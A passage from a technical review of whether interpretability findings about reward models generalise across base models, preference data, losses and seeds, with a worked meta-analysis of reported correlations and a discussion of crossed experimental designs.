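Training only the head preserves the base model's hidden states exactly. LoRA doesn't necessarily preserve them better than full training, because it limits the rank of the weight update and not its size. The loss also affects how much is preserved, as with the regularised reward models that seem to keep their bases' values. None of the reward model studies above examined the internals of the same base model after both LoRA and full training.

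### Ratings or comparisons

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison of losses in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*. They trained 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, as reward models in two ways. One used the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs. The other used regression on ratings of several qualities, which they combined into one score with weights chosen on validation pairs. Both methods used largely the same responses. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for some of the models.

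| Base model | Regression | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 88.1% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Falcon3 10B | 85.9% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.2% | 68.7% |
| Phi-3-small | 72.4% | 74.1% |
| Falcon3 1B | 53.9% | 54.8% |

Regression did better than Bradley–Terry training for 37 of the 40 base models, averaging about 76% compared with 63%. Ahrabian and colleagues say the gap is much smaller for stronger models, such as Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but Gemma's gap of 15.8 points is above average. They also found Bradley–Terry training less stable and more prone to overfitting. Some of its low scores may therefore reflect training that went badly on a small dataset, so the results don't show that training on ratings is always better.

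More important for generalization, the ranking of the bases depended on the loss. Across the 40 bases, the regression and Bradley–Terry scores had a correlation of only about 0.37. Falcon3 10B ranked third with regression but close to the bottom with Bradley–Terry, while Phi-3-small ranked second with Bradley–Terry but about thirtieth with regression. There is only one score per base and loss, so we can't tell how much of this is seed noise. Still, it is a reason not to attribute the differences between Skywork and ArmoRM to any one cause, since those models differ in both their loss and their number of output directions.

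Accuracy depended strongly on the base model under either loss, ranging from 54% to 88% with regression and from 55% to 76% with Bradley–Terry. In each of three size groups, the best base model scored 3 to 14 points higher than the Llama 3 models. The 14-point gap is between a Gemma model with 2.6 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1.2 billion, so size probably explains part of it.

Reward models can also differ when they start from different versions of the same base model. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models by regression from several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy was 72.9% when training started from the original pretrained model and 84.2% when it started from a version that the Allen Institute had fine-tuned on example responses. It fell to 81.6% with the version the institute then trained on preferences, and to 80.2% with the version it trained further by reinforcement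 learning. Interpretability researchers who compare two "Llama-based" reward models therefore need to check which version of Llama each one started from.

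## How findings carry over between preference domains

Suppose a researcher finds that a reward model trained on safety data uses certain neurons to penalise threats. The finding might not hold when the same model scores maths answers, or in a model trained on other preference data. To test the first possibility, researchers need only run the same model on new texts, as Nadaf did with Skywork and ArmoRM on pairs from several domains. Testing the second requires several models that differ only in their training data, and few researchers have trained such models.

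### Training for helpfulness or harmlessness

Tanwar and Atanasova come closest to this design with their 54 reward models. They trained all the weights of six base models, of up to 1.7 billion parameters, separately on the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness pairs, and both together.

The choice of data could reverse a model's preferences. On dangerous requests, the harmless models scored the refusal higher in 96% of pairs, while the helpful models did so in 0.2%. On requests that sound alarming but deserve an answer, the helpful models were right 91% of the time and the harmless models 6%.

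The harmless models also did better on four adversarial tests in which the worse response looks good on the surface. They chose the better response in 64–74% of pairs, compared with 21–41% for the helpful models. Tanwar and Atanasova take this as a sign that harmlessness training makes reward models more robust to misleading responses. But the harmless models were right in only 16–38% of pairs from AlpacaEval, an ordinary test of following instructions. A tendency to give lower scores to any response that looks helpful would explain both results, even if the models were no better at judging whether a response follows the instructions.

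To compare the networks internally, Tanwar and Atanasova listed the most active 10% of neurons in each model. For helpful and harmless models, about 50% of the neurons on at least one list were on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer.

That 30% overlap is high, since two random lists would overlap by only about 5% if the selected neurons were spread evenly through the network. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both models having their most active neurons in the same layers, mainly the late ones. Some of the rest may come from the base model, because a neuron that is active on almost any text will appear on both lists. Tanwar and Atanasova don't report a comparison with the base model's own most active neurons or one between two harmless models with different seeds, both of which would help here.

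### What the shared neurons do

Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off three groups of neurons in the mixed models. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Neurons switched off | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 61.0% | 50.5% |
| On both lists | −10.0 | −4.4 |
| Only on the harmless list | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Only on the helpful list | 0.0 | −0.8 |

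The shared neurons clearly matter more, even after accounting for the size of their group, which should be about twice that of each of the others. But the averages combine large changes in both directions. Accuracy fell by 21 points on the hard AlpacaEval pairs and rose by 14 on one of the adversarial tests.

Without the shared neurons, the mixed models' accuracy moved towards 50%, the result of guessing, on 16 of the 17 RewardBench tasks. It fell from 94% to 73% on the hard AlpacaEval pairs and rose from 22% to 36% on the adversarial test. The models' choices seem to become more random, which looks like an improvement on tasks where a model previously scored below chance.

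The same explanation may also apply to Tanwar and Atanasova's conclusion that neurons for one objective suppress the other. Switching off the helpful models' top neurons raised the models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5 points, but that accuracy had started at about 30%.

In the patching experiment, Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activity into a mixed model, once from the helpful model and once from the harmless model with the same base. A task scored +1 if both patches changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect. The average score was −0.50 on harmlessness tasks, compared with +0.38 for random neurons, and −0.04 on helpfulness tasks, compared with +0.09. Seven of the eight harmlessness tasks had negative scores, while eight of the 17 helpfulness tasks had negative scores and seven had positive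 ones. The score doesn't reflect the size of the changes.

The two specialised models push the mixed model in opposite directions on harmlessness tasks, while helpfulness tasks show no clear pattern. This shows that neurons in the same location don't necessarily have the same function in different models. A researcher who finds an important neuron in the helpful model can reasonably expect it to matter in the harmless model too, but can't predict whether it will favour the same responses.

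Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons encode incompatible representations. A milder explanation is that some late neurons simply encode the network's overall judgment of a response. A refusal would then make such a neuron active in the harmless model and inactive in the helpful one. Copying it from one model or the other would push the mixed model in opposite directions, even though the neuron has the same function in both. Researchers could check this with responses on which the two models agree, such as a sensible answer and gibberish, because a neuron that encodes overall judgment should behave similarly in both models on those responses.

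### Consistency across bases and seeds

Tanwar and Atanasova's appendix reports the shared-neuron results only as averages over all the base models, so we can't tell how consistent they are. It gives separate results for a related experiment that removed each model's own top 10% of neurons. The table shows the change in average accuracy on harmlessness tasks, in percentage points.

| Base model | Harmless reward model | Mixed reward model |
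|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −1.5 | −4.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | −17.3 | −13.5 |
| GPT-2 large | +0.2 | −5.4 |
| SmolLM2 135M | −14.6 | −9.5 |
| SmolLM2 360M | −19.6 | −18.7 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −24.5 | −27.6 |

The effect grows with size in the SmolLM2 family but not in GPT-2. Tanwar and Atanasova consider GPT-2 large peculiar because choosing neurons differently also had little effect there. But GPT-2 small also showed almost no effect, so the procedure failed to find very influential neurons in two of the six harmless models.

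In GPT-2 medium, the ablation reversed the harmless version's preference for refusals rather than just making its choices random. Turning off its top neurons lowered its accuracy from 99.6% to 39.4% on requests it should refuse and raised it from 6.0% to 70.9% on alarming-sounding requests it should answer.

Seeds made less difference to overall accuracy than bases did. On held-out HH-RLHF pairs, the reported spread between seeds was at most 1.1 points in 17 of the 18 combinations of base and training data, and 3.5 points in the other, GPT-2 large trained on both kinds of data. The spread was sometimes much larger on individual tests, reaching 16 points on one with only 28 pairs.

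### One network on three datasets

Each of ArmoRM's 19 outputs has a label, so researchers can test the same network on different data. One independent researcher counted an output as passing if it was higher for the response people preferred in at least 65% of pairs and the difference was statistically significant. One output passed on 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, 17 passed on RewardBench, and 18 passed on HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses from Nvidia.

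On HH-RLHF, four outputs appear to predict human judgment above chance, so the researcher's summary that only one did is too strong. The other three were right in 57–61% of pairs, and with 800 pairs anything above about 54% is unlikely to be luck.

Predicting preferences is also the wrong test for some outputs. The verbosity output should measure how wordy a response is, whether or not people like wordiness. Its 39% on HH-RLHF may mean that people there tended to prefer the shorter response. On 200 HelpSteer2 pairs that differed clearly in verbosity and little in other rated qualities, it was higher for the wordier response 95% of the time, so its label fits well. The helpfulness output was higher for the more helpful response in only 67% of the corresponding helpfulness pairs. Four outputs with other labels did slightly better on those pairs, so the helpfulness label doesn't distinguish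 its output from several others.

Another problem with the HH-RLHF sample is that the researcher took the first 800 pairs instead of choosing them at random, and the dataset stores its harmlessness and helpfulness pairs separately. If all 800 were harmlessness pairs, the helpfulness output's 43% accuracy would be unsurprising, since the safer response is often the less helpful one. Some of the audit's labels, such as "engagement" and "depth", also don't match the names that ArmoRM's developers gave its outputs. The verbosity result is the most trustworthy, but ArmoRM learned that output from an earlier HelpSteer dataset, so the test data were similar to its training data.

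### What probes find in differently trained models

A probe can check whether reward models with different training data contain the same information. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, MRMBench, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze each reward model and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden state, using 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses for each of six qualities. The table shows the accuracy of some of these classifiers on the easier version of the benchmark, which has two classes per quality.

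| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 80.4% | 66.3% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 89.1% | 79.1% |
| GPM (Llama 3.1 8B) | 90.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% | 69.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| FsfairX (Llama 3 8B) | 83.2% | 66.0% | 69.8% | 68.8% | 90.8% | 79.5% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5% | 71.7% | 74.5% | 72.5% | 90.9% | 82.2% |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences well, but that none ranks high on every quality. The last row, for RM-Gemma-2B, casts doubt on both conclusions. Its accuracy on harmlessness is 54.5% in the easier version of the task and 45.5% in the harder version, which divides the harmful responses into two classes. These figures add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the classifier called every response harmful in one version and harmless in the other. The model's other scores may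 also come from a classifier that always gives the most common answer, since five of the reward models have exactly 90.9% on complexity and none exceeds RM-Gemma-2B's 74.5% on correctness.

If this is right, the easier version reveals little about most of the qualities. The exception is harmlessness, where probe accuracy is far above 54.5% for several models. But the Llama chat model already reaches 80.4% on harmlessness, so most of the information was probably present before preference training. (Huo and colleagues describe their baselines in one place as trained on preference data, but their comparison makes sense only if the baselines weren't.) Metric invariance would also require two reward models' scores to depend on harmlessness to the same degree, which equal probe accuracy wouldn't show.

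Huo and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts anything useful by training ten reward models from two Llama bases on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs and using each one to train a chatbot. For every quality, probe accuracy on the harder version had a correlation above 0.8 with the chatbot's win rate against its untrained version. But a larger base and more data could improve both probe accuracy and win rate, so the correlation doesn't show that the probed information made the chatbots better.

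Another of their experiments suggests a way to detect unfamiliar data. They grouped the hidden states of benchmark responses into clusters and measured how far each new response was from the nearest cluster centre. Ignoring distant responses while training a chatbot raised its win rate from 57.4% to 62.5%, whereas ignoring the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. These figures come from one training run. Interpretability researchers could use a similar distance to flag new texts that differ too much from those a finding was based on.

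### Shortcuts that belong to one dataset

Preference data also contain regularities that have little to do with quality, and a reward model may learn them as shortcuts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for these shortcuts by training the same base model, Llama 3.2 1B, on two datasets of conversations. In PRISM, the first responses in each conversation came from 21 chatbots. In the other, which they call COMMUNITY, a single Llama model wrote all the responses.

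For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the users. Each preference pair was in the training data of 20 models and missing from the other five. Its memorization score is

memorization = P(correct | trained on the pair) − P(correct | not trained on it),

where P is the average probability that the models give to the choice the person made. If it is 0.9 with the pair in training and 0.4 without it, the score is 0.5, and the models needed to see that pair to get it right. Verhoeven and colleagues then tried to predict these scores from 84 features of the responses and from information about the users and chatbots. The predictions explained 39% of the variance in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY.

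In PRISM, one of the strongest predictors was which chatbot had written each response. The reward models learned to favour the style of chatbots that people generally liked, and had to memorise cases in which someone preferred a response from a less popular one. This shortcut can't arise within COMMUNITY, because all its responses have the same author. A feature that detects one chatbot's style in a PRISM-trained reward model might therefore have no counterpart in a COMMUNITY-trained one, even though both have the same base model.

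In COMMUNITY, the models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this another artefact of how the dataset was made. However, the reward models saw only the conversations, not who took part in them. These people may instead have had different preferences, which the models could learn only from data from this group.

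The size of a person's preference strongly predicted performance on training pairs in both datasets. When someone liked one response much better than the other, the models became very confident about that pair, but this hardly helped on unseen pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since easy pairs shouldn't need memorising. In PRISM, the effect is partly due to the training loss, which used the size of the preference.

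In both datasets, the models also tended to favour longer, more complex or more compliant responses on unseen pairs, and they had to memorise many of the cases in which people preferred a short answer or a refusal. Repeating the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model led to the same conclusions. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these are associations, which nobody has tested by changing the networks.

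A finding that recurs in two datasets is better supported than a finding from one, but both datasets consist of ordinary conversations judged by the people who took part in them. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmless models strongly preferred refusals, and several of the newer models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised long maths answers. So even the tendency of reward models to favour long, compliant responses depends on the preferences in their training data.

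### When the request changes the right answer

Prompts can also cover subjects familiar to a reward model but express unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests this with 1,097 sets of four responses that differ in style, such as a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a casual explanation for teenagers. For each response, language models wrote a prompt intended to make it the best of the four. A reward model that always ranked the styles the same way would therefore be right only a quarter of the time when choosing among all four, and half the time when comparing two.

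Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and scoring methods, and the best chose the right response out of four in 49% of cases. The table shows accuracy on pairs for some of these models and methods.

| Reward model | Chat | Writing | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 73.1% | 67.7% | 65.9% | 73.2% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.0% | 65.7% | 63.8% | 71.5% |
| Skywork V1, Llama 3.1 8B | 66.9% | 63.5% | 61.9% | 66.4% |
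| Tulu 3, Llama 3.1 8B | 65.1% | 62.4% | 59.2% | 63.9% |
| Tulu 3, implicit reward | 56.4% | 56.0% | 54.1% | 55.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every domain, so the comparison between them carries over well. The three with a Llama 3.1 8B base and a reward head differ by several points, presumably because of their training data and recipes. Reasoning was the hardest domain for the models with a reward head, whereas language models prompted to act as judges mostly did worst on writing. Zhou and Li suggest that long texts distract the judges, and that maths and code leave less room for differences in style.

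Each model also received two paraphrases of every prompt. Skywork's Qwen-based model, the most accurate on pairs, ranked the four responses identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. A result on style based on one wording of each prompt may therefore not hold when the prompts are paraphrased. Consistency alone doesn't show that a model is good, though, since a model that ignored the prompt would always be consistent.

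*RMGAP* is a limited test of whether reward models can serve people with different tastes. Language models wrote all the responses and tailored prompts, and everything is in English. Each prompt also makes the desired style fairly clear, which real users often don't do, so a reward model that misses the style may be failing to follow instructions rather than to account for different tastes.

The design would still be useful for interpretability because it keeps the responses fixed while changing what counts as a good one. A researcher who has found a verbosity direction in a reward model could measure how much it contributes to the score of the same long response under each of the four prompts. If the contribution hardly changes, the model rewards long or short answers regardless of the prompt. If it rises when detail is requested, a verbosity bias measured with one kind of prompt may not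 appear with another.

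## Measuring how much an effect varies across reward models

Comparisons of several reward models often report only how many models showed a result. Fein and colleagues' correction for length worked in four models out of five, and Christian and colleagues found that frequent words scored higher in eight out of ten. To know what to expect from another reward model, readers need the size of the effect in each model and how much those sizes differ. Medical researchers have the same problem when trials of one drug give different results. They use meta-analysis, a set of methods for combining the results of separate studies, which can also measure how much the true effects vary.

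### What a count leaves out

Researchers usually say a reward model shows an effect if the result passes a significance test, but passing depends on the amount of data as well as the effect. Suppose an effect is equally strong in ten reward models and each test has a 50% chance of detecting it. About 89% of the time, between three and seven models will pass, and a researcher might conclude that the others work differently. Testing more models doesn't help, because the share that passes will approach one half. Large samples can also hide real differences between models. A test on 256,000 tokens can detect a tiny effect, so all ten models might pass even if the effect is fifty times larger in one than in another.

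Comparing models by whether an effect is statistically significant in each is also misleading. Suppose an effect is 0.30 in one model and 0.18 in another, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the 0.30 is significant at the 5% level, but the difference between the models is 0.12 with a standard error of 0.14, which could easily be chance. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the medical research organisation Cochrane's handbook, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) warn that a significant result in one group of studies and a non-significant result in another don't show that the difference between the groups matters.

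Counts also discard the size of each effect. Nadaf reports six correlations between attribution and patching effects, and counting the negative ones treats −0.445 and −0.067 as the same finding. The counts in the results caption are also wrong. They are three negative and two significant correlations, but the results contain four negative and three significant ones.

### The random-effects model

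The usual model for effects that may differ is

yᵢ = μ + uᵢ + eᵢ

where yᵢ is the effect measured in reward model i and μ is the average effect. The term uᵢ is the difference between this model's true effect and the average, and eᵢ is sampling error, which arises because researchers test each model on a limited set of texts. The variance of eᵢ is the square of the standard error, sᵢ². The variance of uᵢ is τ², so τ is the standard deviation of the true effects, in the same units as the effect itself. Researchers usually assume that uᵢ follows a normal distribution.

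Cochran's Q measures how far apart the results are, relative to their sampling error:

Q = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)², with wᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and ȳ = Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ.

If all k models have the same true effect, Q is k − 1 on average. A much larger value is evidence of heterogeneity. With few models the test often misses real differences, so a small Q doesn't show that the models are alike. Two other statistics use the excess of Q over k − 1:

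τ² = (Q − (k − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ)

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Both count as zero if the result is negative. This formula for τ² is the simplest of several.

I² is the share of variation in measured effects that comes from true differences rather than sampling error. Researchers often mistake it for the amount of variation. Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues, in *Basics of meta-analysis*, give the example of a treatment with an average effect of 50 points. We want to know whether the effect varies from 40 to 60 between populations or from 10 to 90, but an I² of 50% is compatible with either.

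The problem is worse for reward models because it is easy to run more texts through them. Suppose the true hedging penalties of a group of reward models have a standard deviation of one percentage point. If each estimate has a standard error of one point, I² is 50%. With a hundred times as many questions, the standard error falls to 0.1 points and I² rises to 99%, even though the models haven't changed and a one-point difference is still too small to matter. An I² of 99% counts as considerable heterogeneity under the rough guide that Deeks and colleagues give for medical trials, though they advise against relying on thresholds.

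A prediction interval presents the variation in the units of the effect. Let M be the average effect, now with weights 1/(sᵢ² + τ²), and SE its standard error. The interval is

M ± t · √(τ² + SE²)

where t is about 2 when there are many models and larger when there are few. A confidence interval for the average uses only SE, which shrinks towards zero as researchers add independent models. The prediction interval also includes τ², which doesn't shrink.

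*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) introduced this interval and illustrated the need for it with two datasets that gave the same average and standard error. One contained eight real medical trials with no detectable heterogeneity, and the other contained 80 invented studies with widely varying effects.

*Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* (Mátrai, Kói and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the results of seven trials of an antidepressant. The drug reduced depression by 3.57 points more than a placebo on a 60-point scale, with a confidence interval from 2.17 to 4.97. The widest prediction interval calculated from these trials ran from a benefit of 8.1 points to a harm of 0.94. The drug clearly works on average, but it may do nothing in some groups of patients. Similarly, reward models could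 penalise hedging on average even if a particular one doesn't.

### Six correlations as an example

Nadaf's six correlations are few enough to work through by hand. The sampling error of a correlation depends on its size, so meta-analysts usually convert correlations to Fisher's z,

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

which has a variance of about 1/(n − 3). Each correlation covers 64 components, so the variance is 1/61. (For rank correlations like these, it is slightly larger.)

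| Domain | Skywork, r | Skywork, z | ArmoRM, r | ArmoRM, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.478 | −0.282 | −0.290 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | −0.261 | +0.125 | +0.126 |
| Safety | −0.067 | −0.067 | +0.075 | +0.075 |

All six have the same weight, 61, and their average is −0.149, or about −0.15 as a correlation. The squared differences from the average add up to 0.273, and multiplying by 61 gives a Q of 16.7. If all the true correlations were equal, the expected Q would be 5, and a Q this large would occur about once in 200 times.

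I² is therefore 11.7/16.7, or 70%. The denominator in the formula for τ² is 366 − 61 = 305, so τ² is 0.038 and τ is about 0.20. The standard error of the average is √((0.038 + 0.016)/6), or 0.095. Higgins and colleagues took t from a distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, here 4, which makes it 2.78. The prediction interval is then

−0.149 ± 2.78 · √(0.038 + 0.009) = −0.75 to 0.46,

or −0.64 to 0.43 after converting back to correlations.

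The confidence interval for the average, from about −0.38 to 0.10, includes zero. Nadaf concludes that attribution doesn't predict causal importance. Taken at face value, the prediction interval supports this conclusion in that a strong positive correlation would be surprising. But the interval includes both negative and positive correlations, and the correlation of 0.32 that Mukherjee and Sitaram found in other reward models lies well inside it.

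The choice of k − 2 is rather arbitrary. *When should meta-analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls it an ad hoc modification, and Mátrai and colleagues find no convincing theoretical basis for it. Deeks and colleagues use k − 1, which gives a slightly narrower interval, from −0.61 to 0.39.

A more serious problem is that prediction intervals are unreliable with so few results. Mátrai and colleagues simulated meta-analyses of seven studies with an I² of 71%, much like this example. Most methods produced 95% intervals that covered only 80–90% of the true effects on average. Coverage also varied a lot between intervals. Half of the t-based intervals covered at least about 98%, while a minority covered far less.

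Q can also be split into variation between the models and variation within them. Skywork's average z is −0.269 and ArmoRM's is −0.030. This difference accounts for 5.2 of the 16.7, with one degree of freedom, and variation within the models accounts for the other 11.4, with four. The correlations within each model vary more than sampling error would explain. Measured against that variation, a difference this large between the models would occur by chance about one time in four. Measured against sampling error alone, the difference would be significant (p = 0.02).

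Differences between the three domains account for most of the variation within the models (10.4 of the 11.4), and helpfulness has the most negative correlation in both models. Nadaf used the first preference pair in each domain, presumably the same three pairs for both models, so the pattern might reflect the domains or just peculiarities of those pairs, such as responses of unequal length, which probably disrupted the patching.

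These figures illustrate the method but are poor evidence about reward models. A variance of 1/61 assumes 64 independent observations, but the components are not independent, because each sublayer in a network works on the output of earlier ones. If the 64 components carried only as much information as 21 independent ones, the six correlations would differ no more than expected by chance, and the estimate of τ would be zero. Each domain also has only one pair, so differences between domains cannot be distinguished from differences between pairs.

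Most importantly, there are only two reward models. If we average each model's three values and treat the models as the cases, k is 2, so k − 2 leaves zero degrees of freedom and the t distribution is undefined. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the critical t value is 12.7 and the prediction interval for a third reward model runs from −0.99 to 0.98, which includes almost every possible correlation.

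### Ten models can be fewer than ten cases

Adding reward models helps less than their number suggests, because many of them are related. The ten in Christian and colleagues' token study came from two families of base model, six from Llama and four from Gemma. Suppose the true effects in two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ, and those in models from different families are unrelated. The number of independent models that would estimate the average equally well is

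n = 100 / (10 + 42ρ).

Each of the six Llama-based models has five relatives in its family and each of the four Gemma-based models has three, which gives the 42. If ρ is 0.5, the ten models carry about as much information as three independent ones. With two families, n cannot exceed 2/ρ, or 4 in this case, however many models from those families researchers add. Adding one model from a third family would raise n more than adding twelve from the same two.

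Nobody seems to have estimated ρ for an interpretability result, and it probably differs between findings. It should be high for traits that reward models inherit from their base models, such as the preference for communion or agency words, and lower for traits that depend mainly on the preference data. Reward models from different families are also related if they share data.

Related models also tend to differ less than models in general, so the estimate of τ is too small and the prediction interval too narrow. Researchers can correct for some of this by modelling the families explicitly, but not for a trait that all open reward models share, because comparing open models with each other can't show whether closed ones lack it.

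Ahrabian and colleagues found that more than half of the top 30 entries on the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models. *RewardBench 2* has since succeeded that benchmark, but there seems to be no comparable count of base models for 2026. Llama's share may well have fallen, since Skywork's second series of reward models uses Qwen3 as well as Llama. Even if two or three model families are now common, they provide only two or three largely independent cases for measuring how much an effect varies.

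Choosing models from the top of a leaderboard, as Christian and colleagues mostly did, may narrow the range further, because reward models that do well on the same benchmark must agree on many of its preference pairs. Results from such models apply most directly to other high-scoring models, which may be what a researcher wants, but they probably understate how much reward models differ overall.

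### Crossing base, data, method and seed

A better approach would be to train reward models specifically for the comparison, because released models such as Skywork and ArmoRM usually differ in several ways at once. In a crossed design, researchers combine every base model with every preference dataset and every training method, and repeat each combination with several random seeds.

Generalizability theory supplies the analysis. Psychologists developed it to find out how much of the variation in test scores comes from the people taking the test and how much from the questions, the raters or the day. For reward models, it would split the variance of an effect into components:

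total = base + data + method + interactions + seed.

The dataset and base model interact if, for example, one dataset strengthens the effect in Gemma-based models but not in Llama-based ones. A large base component would mean that a finding about Llama-based models needs testing on other families. If the seed component were large, even a reward model's developer couldn't rely on the finding after retraining the model.

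Researchers estimate the components from mean squares, which are sums of squared deviations divided by their degrees of freedom. With one result for each combination of b bases and d datasets,

base component = (MS(base) − MS(rest)) / d.

Nadaf's six correlations form a small table of this kind, with two models in place of the bases and three pairs in place of the datasets. The mean squares are 0.086 for models, 0.085 for pairs and 0.008 for the residual, which give variance components of about 0.026, 0.038 and 0.008. The residual includes sampling error. With so few models and pairs, these estimates are little better than guesses. If they were accurate, the choice of pair would matter more than the choice of model, and testing more models on the same three pairs would miss the largest source of variation.

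The components also help researchers plan the next experiment. Suppose earlier work put them at 0.04 for the base, 0.02 for the data, 0.01 for the interaction between the two and 0.01 for the seed. With b bases, d datasets and s seeds, the variance of the average effect is

0.04/b + 0.02/d + 0.01/(bd) + 0.01/(bds).

The table compares three ways to spend a budget of 36 reward models.

| Bases | Datasets | Seeds | Standard error of the average |
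|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.10 |

Spreading the budget over more base models gives the most precise average. But with one seed per combination, researchers can't separate seed noise from interactions, so it would make sense to run at least some combinations with more than one seed.

Existing studies have used parts of this design. Tanwar and Atanasova crossed bases, data and seeds, but used one training method and small models. Ahrabian and colleagues crossed bases with training methods, but report no repeated runs. They also chose a learning rate for each model and kept the checkpoint with the best validation results, which is sensible for building good reward models but adds another difference between them. Eisenstein and colleagues crossed pretraining seeds with fine-tuning seeds for a single type of base. Adding a second training method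 to Tanwar and Atanasova's design would take 108 reward models, twice as many as they trained, which is feasible for small models but expensive for large ones.

The components that belong in a prediction interval depend on what someone wants to predict. A developer who retrains the same recipe needs only the seed component. A researcher who wants to predict the effect in a reward model with a new base but familiar data and methods also needs the base component and its interactions. Predicting the effect in a commercial reward model, for which the base, data and method are all unknown, requires every component and gives the widest interval.

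### What many-laboratory projects found

Psychologists have measured heterogeneity directly by having many laboratories repeat the same study. *Kinds of Replication* describes one such project, Many Labs 2, which tested 28 published findings on 15,305 people in 36 countries and replicated only 15 of them. Whether an effect appeared mostly depended little on which laboratory ran the study or who took part. Effect sizes varied somewhat, especially for the larger effects. A separate review of 68 effects from similar projects found little or no heterogeneity in most of them.

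Changing the study itself seems to matter more than changing the participants. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, reanalysed 86 meta-analyses in which only one thing varied. They measured heterogeneity with

H = √((σ² + τ²)/σ²),

where σ² is the sampling variance. H is 1 when there is no heterogeneity, and an H of 2 means that the usual standard error should be twice as large. The table also gives τ in standard deviation units where it was available.

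| What varied | Meta-analyses | Median H | Median τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 70 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Study design | 11 | 3.36 | 0.23 |
| Statistical analysis | 5 | 4.08 | – |

Like I², H is higher when studies are larger, even if the true effects vary no more. τ doesn't have this problem, and its values still suggest that designs matter about four times as much as populations. But the results on design come from only two papers and those on analysis from three. One of the five values for analysis fell from 12.69 to 2.72 when Holzmeister and colleagues removed two outliers. Critics also argue that studies with many analysts exaggerate the variation, because the analysts may interpret a vague question differently.

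Small differences in procedure can greatly change the size of a measured effect. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* describes how Lewis and Frank tried to replicate an experiment on how people learn categories. The original effect was 1.49 standard deviations, but they found only 0.17. Over four more attempts, they removed minor differences between their procedure and the original, such as how varied the examples were, and the effect rose to 0.71.

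In the analogy with psychology studies, reward models correspond to the participants, prompts and response pairs to the study design, and the interpretability method, such as attribution or patching, to the analysis. Results on circuits and on ablation both depended on the exact method, which suggests that the analysis matters a lot. If effects vary here as they do in psychology, running one script with one set of prompts on ten reward models will miss much of the variation.

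However, reward models may differ from each other more than groups of people do. In Tanwar and Atanasova's models, changing the preference data almost completely reversed the response to dangerous requests. Changing the laboratory had no comparable effect in these psychology projects. Low heterogeneity between populations in psychology is therefore not evidence that heterogeneity between reward models will also be low.

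### Whether the models are a sample of anything

One objection, in line with Trott's argument about language models, is that all these statistics require a random sample, and the available reward models aren't one. Psychology has had a milder version of this problem, because its studies have long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western, industrialised countries.

Higgins and colleagues answer the same objection about medical trials, which aren't drawn at random either, since researchers design each one in light of earlier results. They argue that a random-effects analysis can instead assume the effects are exchangeable, meaning that we expect them to be similar but not identical and have no reason to predict which will be larger. Formally, swapping the labels of the studies leaves our expectations unchanged. This assumption is a judgment about what we know, so it doesn't require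 any sampling procedure.

Researchers can treat reward models as exchangeable for some predictions but not all. A researcher about to test three new models with scalar heads, similar training data and bases from different families may have no idea which will penalise hedging most, and can then treat them as exchangeable. If two of the models shared a base, the researcher would have reason to expect those two to be more alike. Higgins and colleagues allow for this by treating effects as exchangeable only after accounting for known differences. But we know that the reward models inside leading laboratories have different training data from the open ones, and they probably differ in size and method too. If those differences could affect the result, a prediction interval from open models doesn't apply to the closed ones.

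Fein and colleagues measured hedging penalties in five reward models, and their results show how much this judgment can affect a prediction interval. The penalties ranged from 9.4 percentage points in the older DeBERTa model to 30.6 in Skywork's smallest model. Because they tested each model on many questions, we can ignore sampling error for a rough calculation. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, the 95% prediction interval for a sixth model runs from −2 to 47 points. Excluding DeBERTa narrows the interval to between 12 and 39 points.

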